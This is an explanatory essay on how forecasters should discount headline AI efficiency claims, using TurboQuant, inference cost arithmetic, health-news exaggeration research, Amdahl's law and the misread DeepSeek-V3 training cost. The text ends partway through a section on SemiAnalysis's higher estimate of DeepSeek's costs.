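# How AI forecasters should discount headline efficiency breakthroughs

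## What an efficiency claim says and why forecasters use it

An AI efficiency claim is a statement that a new method does the same work with less computation, memory, time or money. Most such claims reach the public as a multiple. On 24 March 2026, Google Research announced TurboQuant, which compresses some of the memory a language model uses while writing an answer. The full headline of a later Tom's Hardware story, *Google's TurboQuant reduces AI LLM cache memory capacity requirements*, includes a cut of "at least six times" and an "up to 8x performance boost" on Nvidia's H100 chips.

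Shares of memory-chip makers fell that week. Quartz reported drops of nearly 5% for Samsung, 6% for SK Hynix and almost 6% for Kioxia. Anyone who sold because of the announcement was forecasting that if AI models need a sixth of the memory, the world will buy less of it. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, thought the sellers were mostly taking profits and that TurboQuant had not changed long-term demand. How much should forecasters let a headline claim of 6x change their estimates of how much memory the industry will buy, or of what it will cost to run a model next year?

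Google's own post, *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026), reports the sixfold saving for one store of data, the KV cache, and the eightfold speed-up for one calculation, the attention scores that set how much weight each earlier word gets. Neither number is the change in what an answer costs. How much they differ from that change depends on how language models work.

### Training and serving a language model

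A language model is a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. An optimizer, the rule that turns those directions into adjustments, then changes all the parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats for weeks. AdamW is the standard that most new optimizers are compared against, and many claims of more efficient training are claims to reach the same error in fewer steps.

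The usual approximation, which also appears in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes 6 × N × D operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which the developer performs once.

Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users, and its costs recur with every request. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide it into two phases. In prefill, the system processes all of the user's text at once. That work splits easily among a chip's many arithmetic units, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the system produces the answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token,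 so memory speed is the limit.

The KV (key-value) cache connects the phases. It holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens so the chip doesn't have to recompute them at every step, and it grows with the length of the text.

Throughput measures the work the whole system does per second, and latency measures how long one user waits. Ma and Patterson give two versions of latency, the time to the first token and the time to the complete answer. Long prompts increase both, as do "reasoning" models, which generate a lot of intermediate text before the user sees anything.

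### Where the money goes

Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Much of that money goes to memory. Nikhil Cherian of Google Cloud says high-performance memory makes up over 75% of the cost of an AI server's parts, as reported in TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, expects the two main kinds of memory chip to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

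The speed of memory is as much of a problem as its price. Ma and Patterson calculate that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while the speed at which those chips could fetch data rose only 17-fold. Data also has to travel between chips, because the largest models don't fit on one. In decode, the chips send each other small, frequent messages, so the delay on each message matters more than how much data the network can carry.

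Then there is hardware that operators pay for and don't use. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from a formula for the simplest case, a model on a single chip with short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the chip's memory read speed in bytes per second, C the operations it can do per second, and b the number of users it serves at once. The left-hand term is the time to read the parameters and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic.

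In round numbers, a chip similar to an H100 can read 4 trillion bytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations per second. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, reading the parameters takes 4 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The operator can add users without slowing anyone down until there are 250, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, a million tokens cost about $2.20 with one user and less than a cent with 250.

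Long conversations reduce how many users a chip can serve at once, because each user's KV cache takes up memory and adds to what the chip must read at each step. A smaller cache could save money by letting more users share the chip. Real systems also fall short of the theoretical peak for reasons such as software overhead and imperfect scheduling. By the figures in *Inference Arithmetic*, hardware in one public benchmark reached 20% to 50% of that peak.

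The same example shows why a single method can have several multiples. Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. Suppose the operator stores each parameter in 1 byte instead of 2. Reading now takes 2 milliseconds, and a lone user gets answers twice as fast. With 250 users nothing changes, because the arithmetic still takes 4 milliseconds. Both 2x and 1x are correct measurements of the same change. (Some chips also compute faster on shorter numbers. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, in which case the full chip gains too.) Amdahl's law is the general rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time.

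### From headline factor to retained share

The headline factor is the multiple that an announcement gives, and the baseline is the method or system that the new one is compared with. The factor depends as much on the baseline as on the new method. For example, a 4-bit format takes an eighth of the space of a 32-bit one, but half the space of an 8-bit one. The baseline may also perform better than the new system. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* describes a small model that got 29.5% on a reasoning test at $0.0007 per task, but ChatGPT, the baseline, scored higher. Sometimes outsiders can't test the baseline. When Hess (2026) reported a 2x saving in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, the natural comparison was OpenAI's own earlier setup, which no outsider can re-run.

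The realised factor is the multiple that independent testers find, or that appears in deployment. Dividing it by the claimed factor is a poor measure of how much of the claim held up. If a company claims 4x and testers find 1x, which means no gain, the division gives 25%, as if a quarter of the claim had held up.

Logarithms fix this. Efficiency gains multiply (a 2x gain on top of another 2x gain makes 4x), and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1x is zero, which is the right value for no gain, and a method that doubles speed sits exactly as far from zero as one that halves it. The retained share, a measure coined for this purpose and not a standard one in the field, is therefore

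retained share = ln(realised factor) / ln(headline factor)

If a company claims a 4x efficiency gain and testers find 2x, the retained share is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.693 / 1.386, or 50%. The testers found one of the two claimed doublings. This example and the ones below are invented.

| Headline factor | Realised factor | Simple division | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 4x | 100% | 100% |
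| 4x | 2x | 50% | 50% |
| 9x | 3x | 33% | 50% |
| 4x | 1x | 25% | 0% |
| 4x | 0.8x | 20% | −16% |
| 2x | 3x | 150% | 158% |

The share is negative when the method makes things slower, as in the fifth row, and exceeds 100% when testers find a larger gain than the company claimed. It is also misleading when the claimed gain is tiny. If someone claims 1.02x and testers find 0.98x, the retained share is about −102%, even though both the claimed and measured effects are small.

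Inverting the formula gives the realised factor, which is the headline factor raised to the power of the retained share. For example, a 6x claim that keeps half its logarithm becomes about 2.4x. A forecaster who knows what share similar claims usually retain can therefore pull a new claim toward that typical value, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the true share is 50%, dismissing the claim entirely is as wrong on this scale as believing all of it.

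Forecasters of AI progress already work in logarithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train the leading language models grows 5x a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods, so the two growth rates add on a log scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, which is about 2.7x a year. Combined with the 5x from hardware and spending, the total is roughly 13x a year. However, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a gain from methods of 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

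### Forecasts that rest on efficiency claims

Forecasters use efficiency claims most directly to predict when a capability will become affordable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In its example, an AI first becomes able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. At 10x a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5x a year, it takes nearly three years to reach $500. A new method that actually saves 2x on top of the trend brings forward the date the job reaches a given price by four or five months. If the headline claimed 4x, a forecaster who took it at face value would expect a shift twice as long.

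The trend itself is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may inflate the measured rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports earlier estimates ranging from 3.23x a year, for the cost of solving problems on one mathematics test, to as much as 1,000x a year, for the price of tokens at some levels of benchmark performance.

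Forecasts of chip and power demand also use efficiency claims, and they can go wrong even when the claims are true. Halving the chip time per answer doesn't necessarily halve the number of chips companies need, because cheaper answers bring more use. Epoch AI finds that leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, but total power use is still rising because companies install chips faster than efficiency improves. Memory followed a similar pattern in 2026. A little over five months after the TurboQuant announcement, TrendForce expected contract prices for server memory to rise by around 270% over the year. That forecast is little evidence about whether the method works, but it does suggest that a sixfold saving on one kind of data was a poor guide to the market.

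The unit of the forecast also matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. A forecaster who counted only arithmetic operations would have missed much of the growth in capacity to serve agents.

Export controls are the third case. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since that year has ended up in China, against 72% in the US. A method that gets 4x the work from every chip lets a Chinese developer do with its limited stock what used to take four times as many chips. If the method is public, American developers gain the same 4x, and the ratio between the two countries' effective computing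 power stays the same. So an efficiency gain affects when a Chinese company will be able to train or serve a model at today's level much more than it affects the size of the gap.

### True, at scale, in use

Any of these forecasts can go wrong in three ways when it relies on an announcement, and evidence about one problem is often poor evidence about the others.

The result may not be true. An independent team can test it by trying to reproduce the number with the same models, hardware and baseline.

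A result may also be true but fail to hold at the model sizes, traffic and hardware that companies use in deployment. The 250-user example shows how a real gain can disappear under load. Scale can also help a method. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data could together account for most of the progress in training methods between 2017 and 2023. The paper finds that both innovations depend on scale, though its evidence is partly extrapolation. If it's right, researchers who tried either one only on small models would have understated its benefit.

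A method that works may still not be widely adopted. In March 2026, Quartz described TurboQuant as a laboratory development that had not been widely deployed. A company may already have something nearly as good, or may decide the engineering isn't worth the effort. Partial adoption also makes the overall gain much smaller. If a company applies a true 4x method to a quarter of its computing, its total computing bill falls by less than a fifth.

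## How claims grow between the paper, the press release and the news

By the time a forecaster reads that a method makes AI six times cheaper, the claim has usually gone from a research paper to a press release or company post, and then to a news story. The writer at any stage can drop a condition that the number depended on. Nobody seems to have tracked AI efficiency claims along this path systematically, but health researchers have tracked health claims this way for more than a decade. The best-known work comes from a group at Cardiff University.

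### 462 press releases from British universities

In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where the exaggeration in health news comes from. They collected all 462 press releases about published health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. Coders compared each release and story with the paper, and counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond anything in the paper.

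Coders can easily disagree about what counts as exaggeration, which is why, as Goldacre (2014), in *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, explains, the team confined itself to three kinds of statement:

- Advice to change behaviour, on a four-level scale from no advice to explicit advice to the general public.
- Causal claims from studies that only observed a correlation. Here the scale had seven levels. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" sits near the bottom and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top.
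- Claims about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

Two people independently coded about a quarter of the releases, and they agreed 91% of the time.

Between 33% and 40% of the releases went beyond the paper, depending on the kind of statement. When a release exaggerated, 58% to 86% of the news stories about it contained a similar exaggeration, compared with 10% to 18% when the release did not. Multiplying those rates by the number of stories in each group gives a rough estimate that 70% to 85% of the stories that exaggerated covered a release that had already exaggerated in the same way.

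Exaggerating didn't measurably help the universities get into the news. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% were followed by at least one news story, compared with 52% of those without. For causal claims the figures were 57% and 50%, and for claims about humans 50% and 43%. The sample is small enough that chance could explain these seven-point gaps. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the data rule out a very large one.

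This design can't establish that releases cause exaggeration in the news. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could independently overstate the same paper in the same way. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point to other evidence that journalists get most science news from releases. They also put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help to draft the releases and approve them.

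### Replications and a randomised trial

The Cardiff group repeated its analysis on 534 releases from eight leading journals, including *Nature* and the *Lancet*. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) reported lower rates of exaggeration but a similar link between exaggeration in releases and in news stories. Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018) tested the link independently in *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), using 129 releases from Dutch universities and medical centres and 185 news stories. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) studied 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the original 20 universities, and this time two people coded everything.

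| Study | Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after such a release | News that exaggerated, after other releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sumner and colleagues, UK universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Causal | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Animal to human | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Sumner and colleagues, journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Causal | 21% | 80% | 26% |
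| Schat and colleagues, Dutch universities, 2015 | Conclusion or causal | 20% | 92% | 6% |
| Bratton and colleagues, UK universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| | Causal | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Animal to human | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The figures in the causal rows barely change from one study to the next. The last replication did not reproduce the advice result, and Bratton and colleagues attribute this to the coding. If a paper linked chocolate to lower disease risk and a press officer added a line about not eating too much of it, the coders had to mark that line as exaggerated advice. Animal-to-human claims fell from 36% of releases to 21%. This may be because most of the universities had signed an agreement in the meantime to be open about their animal research, including in press releases. If so, the rate of exaggeration depends on what institutions commit to, and a rate from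 one field or decade is a poor guide to another.

Unlike the Cardiff team, the Dutch team found that exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to get into the news (interval 1.02 to 2.04). This matters to a forecaster who only hears about claims that made the news. If 20% of all releases are exaggerated and the Dutch estimate is right, about 27% of the releases behind the news are exaggerated.

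*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) used a randomised trial to test whether the wording of press releases affects news coverage. Nine press offices sent in drafts, and the researchers analysed 312 of them. For a random selection, they suggested rewording the headline and main claim to match the strength of the evidence, adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause, or both. The control drafts got an irrelevant edit, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could refuse the edits. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which release had received which edit.

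In the groups as randomised, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence where the researchers had suggested rewording the press release, against 52% where they hadn't, a small but statistically significant difference. For the main claims in the text, the difference between 62% and 60% wasn't significant. When the releases are sorted by what they contained on publication, news headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the release's headline did, and 32% if it didn't. But this second comparison ignores the randomisation, so it's only a correlation, like the earlier studies.

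The likely reason for the gap is that the press offices had already become more careful. Among the observational studies, 76% of release headlines were suitably cautious in the groups that got suggestions, compared with 70% in the groups that didn't. A six-point difference in releases can't produce a thirty-point difference in the news. So the trial provides some causal evidence that news headlines respond to releases, but a very poor estimate of how strongly. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, describe the same shift towards caution after the 2014 study, though a change over time can't show that the study caused it.

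The trial also found that suggesting more cautious wording did not reduce coverage, with 55% of releases covered either way. When a release explicitly discussed whether the evidence could show cause, 20% of the stories did too, compared with fewer than 1% when the release didn't. Even when the release contained this caveat, most stories left it out, so a news story without caveats is almost no evidence that the research had none.

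### Spin inside the paper

All the Cardiff studies take the paper as their baseline, so they can't detect a paper that oversells its own results. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) examined 70 press releases about randomised medical trials, along with the papers' abstracts. They looked for spin, meaning presentation that emphasises a treatment's benefit more than the results support. Typically, an abstract with spin highlighted a favourable subgroup or treated "no significant difference" as proof that two treatments work equally well.

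In the study, 40% of the abstracts had spin in their conclusions, and 47% of the press releases had spin. It appeared in 26 of the 28 releases whose abstracts had it, and in 7 of the 42 whose abstracts didn't. Among the 41 trials with news coverage, 17 abstracts, 19 releases and 21 news stories had spin. Most of the distortion was already in the abstracts, and each later step added a little.

This seems to contradict the Cardiff result that exaggeration mostly enters at the press release, but the two teams measured from different points. Sumner and colleagues compared releases with the strongest statements in the paper's own abstract and discussion. Yavchitz and colleagues compared the abstract with the trial's results. Both can be right, in which case the claim grows first when the authors summarise their results and again when the university publicises the summary. (The evidence here is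 thinner than Cardiff's. The sample is small, and the coders' agreement on spin was only moderate.)

Assessors who read the full papers judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of trials, compared with 79% for assessors who read only the press releases.

*Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* reports that 88% of 130 health stories on Google News contained spin, but it doesn't trace where the spin came from, so the figure doesn't show how claims grow between the paper and the news.

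More recent work supports reading past the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections of the same article. The discussion section was the most cautious in six of eight journals, including *Electronics*, the closest to computing. The ratings come from one model, and Thelwall didn't check them against human readers because the question was how a model would interpret the text.

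*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares 1.1 million pairs of matching findings from papers and news, and finds that journalists tended to tone down findings from the abstract. The findings that were stronger in the news more often came from the papers' limitations sections, which fits with the disappearing caveats in the Cardiff trial. Scientists may also simply write more cautiously in that section.

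### Hype in AI papers and AI news

For AI research, the available evidence is more about the language of claims than their accuracy. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational words in abstracts from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The rate rose about 50%, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. Abstracts outside machine learning changed more slowly. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found something similar in a study of 17 million papers. Computer science has overtaken business as the field that uses the most hype terms. In the four fields they examined closely, papers with the strongest signs of AI writing used about 30% more hype terms than papers with the weakest.

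An efficiency forecaster should be careful with these counts. The list that Cunningham and colleagues used includes "novel", "robust" and "efficient", so an abstract about efficient attention gets a point just for naming its subject. The words that mark AI writing include "groundbreaking", so the scores for hype and for AI writing may partly measure the same thing. A soberly written paper can still overstate its efficiency gain. The studies are decent evidence that authors in the field promote their work more heavily than they used to, but weak evidence about whether any particular 4x claim is inflated.

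The evidence on how critically the news covers AI is mixed. An older Reuters Institute analysis, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that nearly 60% of articles in six UK outlets focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The institute's director, Nielsen, writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporters often take claims at face value. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of US, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that found their coverage more nuanced and critical than people had assumed.

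*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. The study found three leading US dailies mostly cautious about AI, but more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Many stories about efficiency gains quote only those sources, because nobody outside the company has tried the method when it is announced.

### When a language model writes the summary

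Many forecasters now learn about papers from chatbot summaries, which can broaden the claims further. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broader if the model dropped a quantity, changed a finding from past to present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. In a summary of an efficiency paper, "reduced cache memory sixfold on the models we tested" might become "reduces AI memory sixfold".

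The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in language models' summaries of medical papers as in human experts' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current OpenAI and Anthropic models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. For questions from newly accepted papers, the models said 43 times that a cited paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31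 of the 34. The experiment tested claims about novelty, so extending the result to efficiency multiples is a guess. Still, it suggests giving the model the whole paper and asking it to check one specific claim, such as whether the authors measured total memory or only the KV cache.

### How much carries over from health to AI efficiency

The causal scale hardly applies here, because measuring a speed-up means running the same job with and without the method. That is an experiment, so confusing correlation with causation isn't usually the problem. A closer parallel is the leap from animals to humans. A result on one small model and one chip is reported as a result about "AI", much as a result in mice is reported as a result about people. In both cases the finding may be correct, but the description of where it applies is too broad. For example, Google's post reported TurboQuant's eightfold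 speed-up for one calculation, and a headline described it as a gain in "performance".

The link between press releases and news coverage probably carries over well to AI. It appeared in two countries and across universities and journals, and the pressures on journalists that might explain it aren't specific to medicine.

The rates apply much less well to AI companies, which differ from universities in some ways that should increase exaggeration and others that should reduce it. A company's researchers, press office and sales team often share an employer and all benefit from a big number, which is a reason to expect more exaggeration. The health evidence suggests that commercial motives aren't necessary, though, since universities with nothing to sell overstated a third or more of their findings. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 45% of releases about trials with commercial funding and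 49% of the others. But they studied only 70 trials, so they could have missed a moderate effect of money, and a funder is less directly involved in writing a release than an employer.

AI papers also often appear without peer review. The Cardiff studies had a refereed paper to measure from, and an AI announcement may have only a preprint or a blog post. How much worse this makes things depends on how much referees remove, and Yavchitz's 40% of abstracts had already passed review. Referees seem to be a leaky filter for spin, so losing them probably matters less than it sounds. (Neither peer review nor any comparison between documents reliably catches a weak baseline, since that problem sits inside the experiment.)

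The biggest difference from health research is that AI speed-ups are often easier to check. A ten-year diet study takes years to repeat, but a stranger with the code and the right chip can often test a speed-up in days. This gives authors a reason to be careful and lets forecasters use test results instead of relying on suspicion. It doesn't help when the claim concerns a private system, such as OpenAI's reported halving of its own serving costs. Those claims are more like the health studies, because the reader has only the company's wording to go on.

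Forecasters can't work out a discount from these findings. The health studies measured how often statements went beyond their sources but not by how much, so a finding that a third of releases exaggerate doesn't justify cutting a claimed gain by a third. Only re-tests can show how much of a claimed gain usually holds up.

### Reading back to the earliest document

The health studies do support finding the earliest document that contains the measurement and noting what each later one dropped. In practice, that means starting with the results section, because the abstract and conclusions may already claim more than the evidence shows. Here is an invented example for a method that compresses the KV cache.

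| Document | Claim | What dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results section | KV cache 4x smaller than a 16-bit cache; throughput 1.3x higher for an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip with long prompts | |
| Abstract | Up to 4x smaller KV cache | The 1.3x, the baseline, the model size, the long prompts |
| Company post | 4x less memory | "Up to", and the words "KV cache" |
| News headline | New method cuts AI's memory needs by 75% | The fact that it's a test result |

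The number stays the same from the paper to the press release to the news, but by the time it reaches the news it refers to something nobody measured. A forecaster who starts from the headline will expect companies to buy far less memory. The results section instead gives a 1.3x gain in throughput under particular conditions, and the forecaster can then ask how common those conditions are.

Sometimes the company's post is the earliest document, so the forecaster has nothing to compare it with and has to treat the missing details (which baseline, which model, how many users) as added uncertainty about the number. It also helps to check whether the paper has been revised, because a later version can correct a figure that news stories still repeat.

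Dropping a condition from a claim doesn't make the original claim false. In the example, the 4x figure still holds for the cache, and a forecaster who dismissed it because the headline was exaggerated would miss a real 1.3x gain.

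## Working out what the headline number measures

Once a forecaster has found the earliest document behind a claim, the next job is to work out what its authors measured. A reliable way to do this is to rewrite the claim as one sentence that names five things:

- the quantity that changed, such as the time one calculation takes, the memory one kind of data occupies, or the cost of a finished answer
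- the baseline, with its version and date
- the conditions, meaning the model, the chip, the length of the text and the number of users at once
- the quality that the authors held constant, and how they checked it
- whether the multiple is a peak or an average

For example, *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster way to compute convolutions, which some language models use instead of attention to combine information from distant parts of a text. It reports speedups of up to 7.93x on the convolutions themselves, compared with the standard AI software library PyTorch, and up to 4.4x end to end. Someone forecasting the cost of running such a model should write that, in the best case tested, the whole model ran 4.4 times as fast on the same chip and computed the same thing.

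The sentence will often have gaps, and a gap in the quality part is usually the most serious. If a method makes the KV cache 4x smaller but lowers the model's test score by three points, the multiple to use is the one it achieves at a setting where the scores match. That might be 2x or 3.5x.

Arguments about baselines are older than modern AI. In 1997 Frigo and Johnson announced a program called the "Fastest Fourier Transform in the West" and reported that it was typically faster than all other publicly available software for computing Fourier transforms. Bernstein, in *The art of FFT benchmarking*, called their benchmarks highly deceptive and accused Frigo and Johnson of leaving out fast competitors or slowing them down.

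### From one part to the whole

Amdahl's law, which the 250-user example relied on, takes only a few lines to derive. A job takes time T, and one step accounts for a share p of it. A new method makes that step s times as fast. The rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T, and the step now takes pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a step takes 20% of a job's running time and becomes 8x faster, the new running time is 0.8 + 0.2/8 = 0.825 of the old one, so the job runs 1.21 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast step would give only 1.25x. If the step took 40% of the time instead, the same 8x speedup would make the job 1.54 times as fast. So forecasters usually learn more by finding out the step's share of the running time than by arguing over whether its speedup is really 8x or 7x.

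Many papers include a breakdown of where the time goes. When authors give both a component multiple s and an overall multiple S, a reader can also work backwards:

p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

For Fu and colleagues' 7.93x and 4.4x, this gives 88%, so the convolutions must have taken most of the model's time if both peaks came from the same test. A service whose chips spend only half their time on convolutions would get about a 1.8x speedup.

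The same arithmetic works for memory and any other total that is a sum of parts. If the KV cache takes up 30% of a chip's memory and a method compresses it 6x, the job needs 0.7 + 0.3/6 = 0.75 of the memory it needed before, a gain of 1.33x.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, and operators often change it. Suppose a chip holds 70 gigabytes of parameters and 30 gigabytes of cache, and serves 30 users with a gigabyte of cache each. After the compression, those users need only 5 gigabytes of cache. If the operator keeps the same users, total memory use falls from 100 gigabytes to 75, a gain of 1.33x. If the operator fills the free space with new users, the chip has room for 180, a gain of 6x. Whether it can answer them fast enough depends on how quickly it reads memory and does arithmetic. So 1.33x is right for a fixed job, but too low for a busy service that had been turning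 users away only because memory was full.

An "up to" figure needs a similar conversion. Say an operator's chips divide their time equally among five kinds of request, and a new method speeds these up by 8x, 3x, 2x, 1.5x and 1.2x. The headline would be "up to 8x", and the plain average of the multiples is 3.1x. The total time, however, falls to

(1/8 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.2) / 5 = 0.49

of what it was, so the real gain is 2.0x. The requests that barely improved now take up most of the time.

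These conversions should come before any discount for exaggeration. An 8x gain on a fifth of the job is a 1.21x gain on the whole job, so the retained share is ln 1.21 / ln 8, or about 9%, even though the 8x was measured accurately and reported honestly. A forecaster who then applies a typical discount should check that it doesn't already include the conversion, to avoid counting the same problem twice.

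### The $5.6 million model

The best-known misreading of an AI efficiency figure involved the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to compute each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time that training took on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

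| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to respond as users want | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate of the chip time's value, not a record of spending. In the sentence after the total, DeepSeek explained that the figure covers only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much that part matters.) A count of chip-hours also leaves out salaries.

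DeepSeek's wording made the misreading easier. The abstract says V3's "full training" required 2.788 million GPU hours, with no caveat, and the introduction refers to "our total training costs". But where the text gives the dollar figure, the caveat is in the next sentence.

The claim is that V3's final training run used H800 time worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour. It includes no baseline, and without one there is no efficiency multiple, so readers supplied both themselves.

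In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model built on V3, and news stories attached the earlier model's cost to the new one. According to TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market*, for instance, DeepSeek said it cost $6 million to create a model on par with OpenAI's o1. The article compares this with an estimated $100 million to $200 million for GPT-4, and puts the losses that followed at about $1 trillion across the stock market and $600 billion for Nvidia. A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that investors worried the new models could threaten the dominance of AI leaders including Nvidia. The V3 report had been public for about a month by then, so the cost figure can't have been the only reason for the fall.

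Academic writers repeated the comparison. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares V3's $5.6 million with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5 million to $6 million with roughly $100 million for GPT-4o. Neither passage mentions which costs DeepSeek excluded, or whether the OpenAI figures exclude the same costs.

The number itself holds up well. Epoch AI checked it with the usual approximation for training compute, counting only active parameters. Multiplying 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported pre-training hours, that is roughly 340 trillion operations per second per chip, about a third of the 1,000 trillion theoretical maximum for an H100-class chip. Epoch AI concluded that the reported numbers were "if anything high" for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling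 Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million.

V3 also looks efficient against a fair baseline. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama's final training took 30.84 million chip-hours on the H100, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3's. This one comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek was 11 times as efficient as the whole industry, since Meta may simply have been wasteful. But a forecaster who dismissed the $5.6 million figure as propaganda would have missed a large, real gain.

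### The correction that went too far

Many people rejected the $6 million figure. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, and that operating them cost another $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two used them for trading, serving models, training and research. Overclock3D's *Researchers reveal real development costs of DeepSeek* quotes SemiAnalysis comparing the $6 million to one item on a product's bill of materials.

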